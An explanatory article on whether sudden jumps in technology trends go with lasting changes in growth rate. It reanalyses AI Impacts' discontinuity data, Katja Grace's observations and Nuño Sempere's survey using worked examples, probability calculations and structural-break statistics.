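# Whether jumps in technology trends are changes in growth rate

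## What is the difference between a jump in a trend and a change in its growth rate?

A jump in a technology trend is a sudden gain that puts the measured quantity well above its previous path. A change in growth rate is a lasting shift in how fast the quantity improves. One new data point is usually not enough to tell them apart, but they lead to very different forecasts. After a jump alone, progress continues at its earlier pace from a higher starting point. After a change to a faster growth rate, the gap between the quantity and its old path keeps widening each year.

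The question in this form comes from work on artificial intelligence. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, wanted to know whether AI might improve abruptly on the way to human-level ability, since an abrupt arrival would be more likely to shift power and surprise people. Its researchers collected precedents from other technologies in the *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in April 2020. That month, Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) discussed the first great Egyptian pyramid, which began a run of five record-breaking pyramids in about a century. Grace wrote that a change in the growth rate seemed to be "the more basic thing going on", and that this was common. If she is right, many famous jumps are just the first visible points in a period of faster progress.

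### Metrics, records and trends

A metric is any quantity that people track over time, such as height in metres or speed in knots. Some metrics get a new value at regular intervals. For example, each Boston marathon produces a new winning time, which can be slower than the previous one.

For other metrics, we have only a record series, a list of successive best values. *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend* (2010) defines a record as an entry larger than every earlier entry in the series, or smaller than every earlier entry where less is better. A record series therefore never gets worse, and it stays flat between records. It can't show whether thirty years without a new tallest building means that builders learned nothing in that time or that they learned a great deal but nobody paid for a taller tower.

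The growth rate is progress per year. In a linear trend, the yearly gain is a fixed number of units. The world record for the 100-metre dash has improved in roughly this way, according to the textbook sidebar *Exponential growth* (2016). In an exponential trend, the yearly gain is a fixed percentage, so the number of units gained rises each year. A metric that starts at 100 and grows 5% a year gains 5 units in its first year, 7.8 in its tenth and 12.6 in its twentieth.

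On an ordinary graph that series curves upward, so a reader could easily think progress was speeding up when the percentage had not changed. The usual remedy is a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. The University of Maryland's *Why does log-transformation unbend the plot of exponential growth?* (2007) uses the example of bacteria that double at every time step. Each doubling moves the point up by the same distance, so the points fall on a straight line.

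A metric that starts at A and grows by a fraction g each year has the value A(1 + g)^t after t years. Its logarithm is log A + t·log(1 + g), which is a straight line in t with slope log(1 + g). In base-10 logarithms, the slope is 0.0212 a year for 5% growth and 0.0414 for 10%. A steeper line on this graph therefore means faster growth, and a bend in the line is a change in the growth rate.

It is usually hard to tell from real data which shape a trend has. *Introduction to Time Series Analysis*, a set of university lecture slides, fits three curves to the Boston winning times: a straight line, an exponential, and a line that bends in 1940 and again in 1980. They account for 74%, 75% and 77% of the variation (the exponential's figure is for the logarithm of the times, so it is not strictly comparable). All three fit reasonably well, so the fits can support either two changes of pace or none.

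### One leap and what may follow it

Suppose a metric stands at 100 and has grown 5% a year for as long as anyone has measured it. A new machine then reaches 150, a jump of 50%. The metric's later path depends on whether its growth rate has also changed.

The suspected break may be a level jump, a one-time gain after which progress continues at its earlier growth rate. Here that rate is 5%, now applied to a base of 150.

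A jump may be part of a rate change, which is a lasting shift to a faster or slower growth rate. Suppose a metric is at 100 when its growth rate rises to 10% a year. It may make a level jump to 150 and then grow at the new rate, or it may grow at the new rate from 100 without a jump.

Or the machine may be a one-off, far above trend but followed by no new records until the old trend catches up. The table gives the best value to date in each case, rounded to whole numbers.

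| Case | Day of the leap | 1 year later | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend, no break | 100 | 105 | 110 | 128 | 163 | 265 |
| One-off | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 163 | 265 |
| Level jump | 150 | 158 | 165 | 191 | 244 | 398 |
| Level jump and rate change | 150 | 165 | 182 | 242 | 389 | 1,009 |
| Rate change alone | 100 | 110 | 121 | 161 | 259 | 673 |

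On the day of the leap, the three cases that contain one are identical. A year later, the level jump and the combined case are still less than 5% apart, which ordinary scatter could easily hide. The combined case is about 60% higher than the level jump after ten years, and two and a half times as high after twenty. The one-off stays at 150 until the ninth year, when ordinary machines, which have kept improving, pass it.

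The last row contains no leap but still ends up above the level jump, because growth of 10% from a base of 100 overtakes growth of 5% from a base of 150 in the ninth year. A rate change alone can also look like a leap if the data are a series of records. At 10% growth, it takes about four and a quarter years to get from 100 to 150. If nobody attempts a record in that time, the list goes straight from 100 to 150, as in the other cases, even though the underlying technology never leapt.

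*The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (Perron, 1989) models the crash of 1929 as a sudden change in the level of macroeconomic series, and the oil price shock of 1973 as a change in the slope of post-war output, which kept growing but more slowly. Perron concluded that these were the only two shocks with persistent effects, and that the other ups and downs were fluctuations around a stable trend. The steamship Great Eastern is an example of a one-off. Grace puts its weight at about five times that of any previous ship, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for about forty years.

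Statisticians have a standard way to write these cases down. The version in *Effect size quantification for interrupted time series analysis*, a paper on methods for Covid-19 research, amounts to this:

Y = a + b·t + c·X + d·(t − s)·X

Y is the expected value at time t, s is the date of the break, and X is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. a is the starting level, b is the old slope, c is the change in level, and d is the change in slope. The trend only jumps in level if d is zero, and only its growth rate changes if c is zero. Setting X to 0 at all times gives the path that the old trend would have taken. For the combined case in the table, with Y as the base-10 logarithm of the metric and t counted from the break, a is 2, b is 0.0212, c is 0.176 and d is 0.0202.

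An effect that lasts a single period needs a separate term in the model. *Some useful predictors*, part of a forecasting textbook, uses a "spike" variable, which is 1 in that period and 0 in all others. This works for a metric that is measured regularly, because an odd value is gone by the next reading. In a series of records, an odd value remains until a later one beats it, so the spike becomes a long flat stretch.

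A growth rate may rise gradually over decades, rather than change at a particular date as assumed so far. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) proves that a statistical test for a break, given enough data from a smoothly accelerating series, will find and date a break even though nothing in particular happened then. A rate change on a graph therefore need not correspond to an invention or other event.

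### Measuring a leap in years

A 50% jump would be enormous for building height but trivial for a metric that doubles every few months. To compare jumps across technologies, AI Impacts converts each one into years of progress in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. It calculates how many years the past trend would have needed to produce the gain since the last data point, then subtracts the years that actually passed.

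Its example uses a linear trend. The last data point, five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been 2 units a year. A new development now reaches 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. Five years have passed, so the development is 95 years ahead of the trend.

Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a long stall followed by a catch-up scores zero, however dramatic it looked to people at the time. If the metric had stayed at 600 for a century and then risen to 800 in one step, the calculation would have been 100 years of progress minus 100 years elapsed.

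For an exponential trend, the number of years of past progress in a jump is log(new value ÷ last value) ÷ log(1 + g), where g is the old annual growth rate. At 5% a year, the invented leap from 100 to 150 equals 8.3 years of progress, with no elapsed time to subtract because it happened overnight. If the trend had grown at 3% a year, the same leap would equal 13.7 years. The measure depends heavily on the past growth rate, which is a source of its weaknesses.

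That difference decides whether the leap counts as a discontinuity, which AI Impacts defines as a new value at least ten years ahead of the extrapolated past trend. Discontinuities of ten to a hundred years are moderate, and those of a hundred years or more are large. The invented leap qualifies at 3% growth but not at 5%. For a discontinuity to be robust, a researcher must also have judged it a clear departure from a well-formed trend. If the earlier points are few or scattered, almost any new value will miss a line drawn through them, so a miss is no great surprise.

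The old rate also depends on judgement. Researchers at AI Impacts chose the stretch of history that seemed to belong to the current trend and decided whether it was linear or exponential, leaning towards exponential in doubtful cases. They then took the average progress between the first and last points of that stretch, rather than fitting a line to all the points.

A years-ahead figure measures the size of a jump but doesn't show what happens afterward. In the invented series, the one-off, the level jump and the combined case are all 8.3 years ahead of the old trend on the day of the jump. The one-off's lead then shrinks to nothing, while the level jump stays 8.3 years ahead permanently. The combined case is almost 18 years ahead after a decade and 27 after two.

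After a single discontinuity, AI Impacts generally kept extrapolating at the old rate to judge the next data point. It accepted that a faster period had begun only after two discontinuities in a row, and then started a new trend at the third point.

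## How often do jumps and changes in growth rate occur together?

In the AI Impacts data, a sharp change in growth rate nearly always came with a jump. Grace found at least one such change in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one coincided with a jump. It is much less clear that jumps usually come with changes in growth rate, since most of them may have come without a lasting one. The count is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the trends overlap and the researchers were looking for jumps.

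### What AI Impacts collected

AI Impacts started from technologies that might have jumped, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, a machine for removing seeds from cotton. Its researchers found candidates through their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from outsiders, for which they offered a bounty in 2015. For each candidate, they looked for historical data on a metric that the technology should have affected. One metric for the cotton gin was the number of pounds a worker could gin in a day. AI Impacts left out many suggestions because it had found no relevant data. It included others with very little data if that was enough to judge a single development.

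The result was 38 trends in 21 areas, including ship size, explosive power, book production, syphilis deaths and chess program ratings. Some areas have several trends. Structure height, for example, has four: the tallest structures ever, the tallest freestanding structures ever, the tallest freestanding structures existing at each date, and the tallest buildings.

The researchers reconsidered each trend's shape and starting point at every data point, but only occasionally changed their judgement (AI Impacts, 2019). A stretch of fast progress may look like a new trend while it lasts, then like noise after a few slow years.

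The researchers found 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large, in 20 of the 38 trends. One event can cause a discontinuity in several trends, so the 88 came from only 63 events. Ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the Great Eastern
- the first and second working transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
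- the Paris Gun, a German long-range gun of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the intercontinental ballistic missile
- YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier materials

At least one large, robust jump appeared in 32% of the trends. AI Impacts treats figures like this as a loose upper bound for technology in general, because it chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The two trends in AI performance (chess ratings and errors in image recognition) had no discontinuity at all.

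### Fourteen trends out of fifteen

Grace judged "at a glance" whether a trend had a relatively sharp change in its rate of progress. She called the result a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it, and said the numbers might be a bit off because nobody had measured this carefully.

Book production in Western Europe, for example, doubled about every 104 years before the printing press and about every 43 years afterwards. There was also a discontinuity at about the same time, but Grace thinks it was not much larger than others in nearby centuries, and that the new growth rate was the clearer effect of the press.

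The published totals give exact values for most cells in a table of the 38 trends. They give only a bound for the others, because the fifteenth trend might contain a discontinuity at another date.

| | At least one discontinuity | No discontinuity | All trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp rate change | at least 14 | at most 1 | 15 |
| No sharp rate change | at most 6 | at least 17 | 23 |
| All trends | 20 | 18 | 38 |

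If rate changes and jumps had nothing to do with each other, we would expect about 8 of the 15 trends to contain a discontinuity (15 × 20 ÷ 38 = 7.9). The actual number is at least 14. To see how unusual that is, suppose someone draws 15 of the 38 trends at random. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the chance of drawing at least 14 of the 20 trends with discontinuities is

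[C(20, 14) × C(18, 1) + C(20, 15)] ÷ C(38, 15) = 0.000046

or about one in 22,000.

This calculation covers only whether a jump and a rate change happened in the same trend. Grace found that they also happened at the same time, which should be a stronger result. How much stronger depends on the number of jumps, because a rate change is more likely to coincide with one by chance in a trend that has many. The 20 trends with any discontinuity averaged 4.4 each. One of them, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships, had eleven in about 25 records, so a rate change at a randomly chosen record would have had a nearly even chance of coinciding with a discontinuity.

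Many of the 88 jumps were also unclear. AI Impacts judged only 20 to be robust, and Grace's count of coincidences includes the others. Grace does not regard the discontinuity in book production as clear, for example.

### Overlapping trends and the hunt for jumps

The figure of one in 22,000 depends on two false assumptions: that there are 38 separate trends, and that each has enough data to show a jump or a rate change if there was one.

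Grace mentions seven trends that the researchers could not class as linear or exponential, usually because data were too hard to find. They were mostly checking whether a single development in these trends could have been a jump, and they found no discontinuities. Such sparse data could hardly have shown a sharp rate change either, so the seven trends add to the group that had neither and make the link look stronger than it is. Without them, 9.7 of the 15 trends would be expected to have a discontinuity by chance, and the probability of at least 14 having one rises to about one in 680.

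The overlap between trends is a bigger problem. Of the 20 trends with discontinuities, four measure structure height, four measure ship size, and three measure speed across the Atlantic. Together these eleven trends supply 62 of the 88 discontinuities. The Pyramid of Djoser counts as a jump in three of the height trends, and Columbus's second voyage counts as one in all three Atlantic trends, which cover passengers, messages and military payloads. AI Impacts had no long record for ships in general, so it measured the Great Eastern against the past trend in Royal Navy ships.

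If we count subjects instead of trends, and treat the three Atlantic areas as one subject, 12 of the 19 subjects had a discontinuity. The strength of the link then depends on which trends make up Grace's fourteen.

In the least favourable case, the fourteen matching trends include all eleven of the overlapping trends, which cover only three subjects. The other three matching trends and the one exception add at most four more subjects. Seven subjects then changed growth rate, and six of those had a jump at the same time. The number expected by chance is 4.4, and six or more would occur by chance about one time in seven, so this would be negligible evidence that jumps and changes in growth rate go together. In the most favourable case, the fourteen include as many different subjects as possible, and the probability falls to about one in 600 or less.

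The truth is probably between these, but it may be closer to the weak end. Outside the three overlapping groups, Grace and AI Impacts describe a marked change of pace in at least five subjects: superconductors, airspeed, light intensity, book production and land speed. Land speed is probably the one exception, since its pace changed abruptly but the researchers found no discontinuity when they measured it against the whole record. If all five are among the fifteen, the least favourable case becomes seven matches in eight subjects, and a result at least that strong would occur by chance about one time in twelve.

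Fourteen out of fifteen may be far higher than the share in a random sample of trends that changed pace, because people nominated technologies that they thought had leapt ahead. A technology that sped up smoothly was unlikely to be nominated, and such cases would count against a link between jumps and changes in growth rate. A recount could settle which trends belong to the fifteen, but it could not correct for how the sample was chosen.

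People remember an invention better if decades of rapid progress followed it, so the list may also be missing jumps that had no such progress after them. It does include some, such as the Great Eastern. But a list built from memory and suggestions will still tend to favour inventions that brought both a jump and faster progress, even if the two are unrelated in technology as a whole.

The same small team also judged both the jumps and the changes in growth rate. It set no numerical threshold for a "relatively sharp" rate change, and team members looking for one could see the jumps on the same graph. A large jump makes the line after it look different, particularly if there are only a few points on either side.

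All ten trends that looked linear at some dates and exponential at others had discontinuities, compared with about half of the 20 trends that kept one shape throughout. A real change in growth rate could make a trend look linear at some dates and exponential at others, but a badly fitted trend will also produce discontinuities, so the method may create some of the link between changing shape and having discontinuities.

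### Do jumps come with rate changes?

By Grace's count, 14 of the 15 trends that changed pace sharply had at least one change that came with a jump. This directly supports the claim that rate changes come with jumps. A forecaster who has just seen a jump needs to know whether jumps come with rate changes, which is a different claim.

The second claim also looks fairly good at the level of whole trends. In at least 14 of the 20 trends with discontinuities, or 70%, a sharp change in growth rate coincided with a discontinuity. But a forecaster sees one jump at a time, and a trend may contain many. The count of trends shows only that at least 14 of the 88 discontinuities, or about one in six, coincided with a rate change. The real number could be much higher, because Grace counted trends rather than individual rate changes, and a trend may have changed pace several times.

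Book production shows how the two shares can differ. It had five discontinuities, three of them before the printing press. If the press brought the only sharp change in the growth rate, then every rate change in this trend came with a jump, but at most two of the five jumps came with a rate change. The early jumps may not have been real advances, because, as Grace points out, a noisy series with a data point every hundred years will sometimes be a hundred years ahead of its trend.

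Whitney's gin is another doubtful case for the second claim. AI Impacts estimates that in 1793 the gin put the amount of cotton a worker could gin 10 to 25 years ahead of trend. Yet American cotton production seems to have grown at the same very fast rate before and after the gin. This evidence is only indirect, because production is a different metric from output per worker, but it doesn't suggest that the jump started a period of faster growth in the industry.

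Grace concluded that if the relationship is real, a discontinuity means a "much heightened chance of further fast progress". That could be true even if most jumps aren't followed by faster growth. In an invented trend with 25 records and one sharp rate change, a record picked at random has a 4% chance of marking the change. If one in six jumps marks a rate change, a jump is about four times as likely to mark one as a random record is. Forecasting faster growth after every jump would still be wrong five times out of six.

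Somewhere between one in six and nearly all of the jumps came with a change in growth rate, and the data are not enough to narrow that range. Narrowing it would require a list of the jumps with the growth rate before and after each, and a rule for how long a new rate must last to count as a change.

Some evidence addresses a narrower question, whether one jump in a trend means there will be others. Of the 20 trends with any discontinuity, 14 had at least two, but of the 16 with a robust discontinuity, only four had a second robust one. Most of the repetition therefore comes from jumps that did not stand out clearly from their trends. This doesn't directly test whether growth sped up, since a faster rate need not produce another jump once the researchers have adopted it as the new trend.

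### Where the jumps clustered

AI Impacts sorted its metrics by what they describe and by how close they come to the purpose of the work. Product metrics describe usable goods or services, and technical metrics describe basic physical quantities. Features are desirable characteristics that are far from the whole purpose, such as a ship's size. Performance proxies come close to the purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker can gin in a day.

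| Type of metric | Trends | Trends with a discontinuity | Discontinuities | Discontinuities per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 13 | 73 | 4.6 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Product performance proxy | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.3 |
| All other types | 8 | 1 | 5 | 0.6 |

Product features had 4.6 discontinuities per trend, and the other 22 metrics together had 0.7. For large discontinuities the figures are 2.0 and 0.3.

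The contrast has limited generality. Going by the counts for each area, the 13 product features with discontinuities cover only five subjects: ships, tall structures, Atlantic crossings, bridges and altitude. Product features are also easier to measure than most other things, as Grace notes, so jumps in them are easier to find. Grace's three metrics for overall value, such as the real price of books, had no discontinuities, but they were especially hard to measure.

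A plausible reason that features jump more often is that a builder can make one feature extreme by giving up something else, such as low cost or usefulness. Anyone with enough money and determination could order a ship far larger than the market wanted. Leaping ahead in overall value is harder because those sacrifices reduce it. Grace asks whether trends jump less when people work harder and more directly on them, but leaves the question open.

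If this explanation is right, it weakens the case for expecting faster growth after a typical jump. A new technique might make the next object easier to build, but a customer's decision to pay for one enormous object does not. The data set is full of sizes, heights and speeds, so it may contain many more jumps caused by such decisions than a forecaster would find in metrics that capture a field's main aim.

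Most of the discontinuities date from after 1800. This may be because records improved, since the researchers did not count a discontinuity where they had too little data to be confident. They found no obvious increase in frequency since 1800, and seven of the nine robust events since 1900 had happened by 1960.

### A sample that nobody chose for its jumps

Nuño Sempere, an independent researcher, tried to remove the selection problem by starting from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors were presumably not thinking about discontinuities. In *Added techprior database* (2020), Sempere recorded for each technology whether a discontinuity was plausible, how big it was, and whether it came at the technology's beginning. For aviation, for example, Sempere rated the Wright brothers as a big discontinuity.

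Of 50 technologies, Sempere thought that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. Twelve of the discontinuities (24% of the sample) were big, including those in printing, radar, transistors and aluminium production. Photography, telephones and the internal combustion engine were among the technologies that probably had none.

These are judgements, mostly from reading Wikipedia articles, and Sempere admitted that a person interested in discontinuities may see too many. A researcher from the AI Impacts project partly checked them against the project's own measurements. The two collections had eight technologies in common, and Sempere had rated seven of them as plausibly big discontinuities. AI Impacts had found a discontinuity in three of those seven, all of them large and robust. If the same fraction of Sempere's twelve big cases passed that test, there would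 be about five in the sample of 50, or 10%. Sempere's own allowance of a third of the twelve gives a similar figure, 8%. Both are far below the 32% in the AI Impacts collection, as we would expect if AI Impacts had succeeded in picking trends that were likely to jump.

Sempere's review provides evidence about how common jumps are. It cannot be used to test Grace's link between jumps and changes in growth rate, because Sempere did not set out to compare growth rates before and after each jump.

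One reader objected that the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress is almost useless. The reader argued that with enough archives, variables and hindsight, a researcher can make any development look continuous, and that even the Industrial Revolution or the coronavirus pandemic follows a smooth line on some graph. The reader preferred to ask whether a development was abrupt for other large groups and their decision-making. For example, European ships may have improved gradually, but that would have mattered little to the Aztecs.

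Sempere replied that the review had not smoothed developments away like this. Radar improved through several versions during the Second World War, but Sempere still counted it as a discontinuity because state funding had made progress so fast. Radar also disrupted German decision-making, since submarines became much less effective once the Allies had it. Sempere added that if hindsight had hidden some jumps, the 24% would be a lower bound.

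The reply addresses the number of big discontinuities, but the reader was right that whether progress counts as discontinuous depends on the metric. According to AI Impacts, nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per unit of weight, but were not clearly any advance in the cost-effectiveness of explosives. Abrupt effects also differ from abrupt progress. A metric's own path still matters for forecasting its next value, however sudden or gradual the effects seem to other people.

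An earlier analysis by Sempere does show directly what followed several jumps. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* examines the record time for travelling around the world and finds up to four discontinuities. The first came in 1586, when later voyages improved on those of the first two explorers. Liners and trains brought the second in 1870, aircraft the third in 1931, and Yuri Gagarin's spaceflight the last in 1961. Sempere measured each jump twice, assuming first that the record falls by a fixed amount of time each year and then that it falls by a fixed percentage. The last column below converts the percentage rates into the years needed to halve the record.

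| Year of jump | Years ahead, fixed amount | Years ahead, fixed percentage | Yearly gain before the jump | Years to halve the record before the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1586 | 203 | 240 | 1.1 days | 660 |
| 1870 | 740 | 1,986 | 0.7 days | 690 |
| 1931 | 11 | 40.5 | 1 day | 31 |
| 1961 | 1 | 27.5 | 6.1 hours | 7.5 |

The percentage growth rate stayed almost the same after the jump of 1586, but the jumps of 1870 and 1931 were each followed by much faster growth. Two of these three jumps therefore coincided with a change in growth rate. The table does not yet show what followed 1961. Sempere trusts the data mainly for 1870 to 1961, so the 1586 jump, the only one without a rate change, is also the least reliable case.

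The result is different when progress in the same records is measured in time saved per year. The yearly gain rose only from 0.7 days to 1 day after 1870, and fell to about a quarter of a day after 1931. Progress after the 1931 jump was therefore several times faster than before in percentage terms, but several times slower in hours. Gagarin's flight is a discontinuity in percentage terms, but only a year ahead of trend in hours.

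## How can a jump be told apart from a change in growth rate?

Faster growth between two measurements lifts the second one above the old trend, just as a jump would, so only later data points can distinguish a jump from a change in growth rate. With yearly measurements and moderate scatter, this takes at least four or five points after the break.

Grace found that a sharp rate change coincided with a discontinuity in 14 of 15 trends. Part of this link comes from the method, because a trend that speeds up without jumping often counts as a discontinuity under the AI Impacts method.

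### How faster growth alone produces a discontinuity

Suppose a metric has always improved at a rate r1. Just after the last data point its growth rate changes to r2, without any jump. The next data point comes Δ years later, by which time the metric has gained r2Δ. At the old rate, that gain would have taken r2Δ/r1 years. AI Impacts subtracts the Δ years that actually passed, so it would put the new point

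(r2/r1)Δ − Δ = (r2/r1 − 1)Δ

years ahead of the old trend. In an exponential trend, r1 and r2 are the yearly increases in the logarithm of the metric, and r2/r1 is the old doubling time divided by the new one.

If a metric stands at 100 when its growth rises from 5% to 10% a year, the ratio r2/r1 is log 1.10 ÷ log 1.05, or 1.954. A next record of 150 would come 4.25 years later, which the formula puts 0.954 × 4.25 = 4.1 years ahead of the old trend, too little to count as a discontinuity. But if nobody sets a record for eleven years, the same change in growth rate will put the next one 10.5 years ahead, enough to count.

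The table shows how far ahead of trend the next point will be after a pure rate change, for different gaps between data points. AI Impacts would class every value of ten or more as a discontinuity.

| New rate ÷ old rate | 1-year gap | 5 years | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 40 | 200 | 400 |
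| 10 | 9 | 45 | 90 | 450 | 900 |

If a metric is measured every fifty years, a 20% increase in its growth rate is enough to produce a discontinuity at the next reading, but if it is measured yearly, growth can become ten times faster without producing one.

A very low old growth rate also inflates the figure, because r1 is in the denominator. Suppose two metrics both speed up to 5% a year, one from 1% and the other from 0.1%. At the next reading, ten years later, the first will be 39 years ahead of its old trend and the second 478 years ahead. A low old rate inflates the figure for actual jumps too, which is why AI Impacts can put the Eiffel Tower about 10,000 years ahead of one height trend and 54 years ahead of another.

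The growth rate may also change partway through the gap. In that case, only the time after the change counts, so Δ in the formula becomes u, the number of years from the change to the new data point.

### Why the third-point rule matters

AI Impacts generally doesn't switch to a faster rate until the third point on the new path. It compares the first two points with the old rate, or with an average that is still mostly the old rate, so a single change in growth rate can produce two discontinuities.

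Suppose a trend has grown steadily for a century, with a record every ten years, and its growth rate then triples. The first new record is (3 − 1) × 10 = 20 years ahead of the old trend. The average rate since the start of the trend is now 1.18 times the old rate, because it includes the first fast decade. Measured against that average, the second new record is (3 ÷ 1.18 − 1) × 10 = 15 years ahead. At the third, the researchers accept the faster trend, so they record no discontinuity. They have therefore recorded two discontinuities, although only the growth rate changed. Some of the repeated discontinuities in the AI Impacts collection could be pairs like this.

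The rule is reasonable for measuring surprise, since a forecaster can learn almost nothing about the new slope from one point far above trend. But under this rule, a sharp rate change will almost always count as a discontinuity when data are sparse. AI Impacts and Grace give the old and new rates for five marked changes in growth rate, and the new rate ranged from 2.4 times the old one to more than 100 times. At the median, about 14 times, a gap of nine or ten months between data points is enough to produce a discontinuity. The Royal Navy tonnage series, by comparison, has about one record per decade.

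We might therefore expect roughly fourteen matches out of fifteen even if none of these rate changes had come with a real jump. Land speed, probably the one exception, fits this explanation because, as Grace points out, its records came so close together that none was far from the average rate over the whole series.

This weakens the evidence that jumps in technology come with faster growth. A discontinuity can still be a warning sign of a rate change, but it is a less reliable one if many discontinuities have other causes, such as real jumps, noise and one-offs.

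### The printing press

Book production in Western Europe is a good case for trying the formula because the data are widely spaced. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* takes its figures from Buringh and van Zanden's *Charting the “Rise of the West”* (2009). It describes each data point as the number of books, both manuscript and printed, produced over the previous hundred years. The points are a century apart up to 1500 and fifty years apart after that. Johannes Gutenberg invented his press around 1439.

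The doubling time was 104 years before the printing press and 43 years after it, which correspond to growth of about 0.7% and 1.6% a year. The data point for 1500 is 180 years ahead of the old trend. Each year of growth at the new rate equals 104 ÷ 43 = 2.42 years at the old rate, a gain of 1.42 years. If the new rate began immediately after the 1400 data point, it would account for 142 of the 180 years. If it began in 1450, it would account for 71.

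AI Impacts published the doubling times and the 180 years, but not the 142 and 71, which are calculated from them. The first requires production to have sped up about four decades before the press existed. That is possible, since paper was replacing parchment and scribes were finding faster ways to copy, but printing could not have caused it. If the faster growth began in 1450, 109 of the 180 years remain unexplained, which is roughly a doubling of production at the old growth rate.

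Both calculations treat the figure for 1500 as the rate of production in that year. A century's total responds more slowly to a change in growth, because it includes decades before the change. Suppose yearly production grew at the old rate until 1450 and at the new rate afterwards. The century's total would then be 17% above the old trend, which is 24 years ahead of it. To put the total 180 years ahead, yearly production would also have had to jump almost fourfold in 1450. Depending on the start date and on how we treat the century totals, faster growth explains from 24 to 142 of the 180 years.

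The next data point is also hard to explain with a single change in growth rate. AI Impacts measured a discontinuity of 138 years in 1550. By then the old trend included the fast fifteenth century, so its average doubling time was about 87 years. A steady doubling time of 43 years would put the 1550 point (87 ÷ 43 − 1) × 50 = 51 years ahead. To be 138 years ahead, production must have doubled about every 23 years between 1500 and 1550. Since 43 years is the average for the whole period after the press, growth must have slowed later. Printing may have greatly raised the level of production over several decades, after which production grew only moderately faster than it had before the press.

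Even a lead of 180 years might be noise in this series. In Buringh and van Zanden's estimates, as listed by the children's encyclopedia Vikidia, production fell by a fifth in the seventh century, rose more than fourfold in both the eighth and the ninth, then fell by a third in the tenth. The fifteenth century's increase was larger than any of these, at more than sixfold. But on a logarithmic scale it was only about one and a half standard deviations above the average of the seven changes up to the thirteenth century.

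Buringh and van Zanden based their manuscript estimates on a sample of surviving manuscripts, with many corrections for places and periods that the sample represents badly. AI Impacts considers the results extremely unreliable. Their figures for printed books are somewhat better, but are probably too low because they leave out books with no surviving copies.

The cost of copying seems to have fallen much more abruptly than production rose. In 1483 the Ripoli Press in Florence charged three florins for each section of a translation of Plato, where a scribe might have charged one. The press's fee covered 1,025 copies and the scribe's would have covered one, so each copy cost about 340 times less. Buringh and van Zanden argue that cheaper books led each literate person to buy more and made learning to read more worthwhile. Those responses take generations, so a level jump in one metric, the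 cost of a copy, could appear as a rate change in another, the number of books produced.

### Splitting a discontinuity into two parts

The same calculation works for any discontinuity with enough data on both sides. If D is the measured discontinuity in years, then

rate part = (r2/r1 − 1)u

level part = D − rate part

The rate part is the lead that faster growth alone would have produced. The level part is the rest of the lead, and it is the size of the jump, measured in years of progress at the old rate. For books in 1500, ignoring the blur from century totals, the rate part is 142 years and the level part is 38 years if the new rate began in 1400, or 71 and 109 years if it began in 1450. When the start date is unknown, as it often is, the time since the new rate began (u) can be anything from zero to the full gap between data points, so the split is a range.

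The new growth rate has to be measured using only points after the jump. The invented metric that jumps from 100 to 150 overnight and then keeps growing at its old 5% a year reaches 244 ten years later. Someone who measures growth from the last value before the jump gets 9.3% a year and concludes that the growth rate nearly doubled. Measuring from 150 gives the same 5% as before, so the rate part is zero.

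A very low old rate inflates both parts of the lead by the same factor, so each part's share of the total is more informative than its size in years. If the rate part makes up 90% of a 5,000-year lead, the lead is mostly a change in growth rate.

The level part is negative when the formula predicts a bigger discontinuity than the researchers measured. The new rate then probably started later than assumed, or growth sped up gradually and had not yet reached its later pace. A large level part can come from a few years of very fast growth between two data points as well as from a single leap, since both give the same result.

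### Testing for a break

Splitting a discontinuity into a level part and a rate part assumes that there was a break in the trend. Economists have worked for decades on tests for such breaks. The three basic models in Perron allow a change in a trend's level, its slope, or both, which matches the distinction here. All three are versions of the standard regression for a trend with a break, in which b is the old slope, c is the change in level and d is the change in slope. The level part of a discontinuity is therefore c/b, and the rate part is (d/b)u.

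For a break at a known date, the usual method is a Chow test. It compares the errors from one line through all the data with the errors from a model that may change at that date. In the version in Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, a set of lecture slides, the test statistic is

F = [(SSE − SSE(s)) ÷ k] ÷ [SSE(s) ÷ (n − m)]

SSE is the sum of squared errors without a break, and SSE(s) is the sum with a break at date s. The number of coefficients that may change is k, the number of observations is n, and the total number of coefficients is m. A large F means that allowing a break greatly improves the fit.

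Usually nobody knows the date beforehand. The standard solution, as *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) explains, is to calculate F at every permitted date and take the largest value. Donald Andrews worked out the general theory for this in 1993. The largest of many values will often be high by chance, so it has to exceed a higher threshold. For a change in one coefficient, the closely related Wald statistic must exceed 6.63 to be significant at the 1% level if the date is known, but 12.16 in one of Hansen's examples if the researcher has searched for the date.

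In another example, Hansen tests a model with seven coefficients for a break in US economic output, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest Wald statistic is 27. If the break date had been known in advance, the probability of a value that high without a break would be about one in 3,000. Allowing for the search over dates raises it to 0.8%, but the formula behind that figure is accurate only for very large samples. When Hansen simulated data of the same length without a break, the probability was 10.6%, too high to conclude that a break had occurred.

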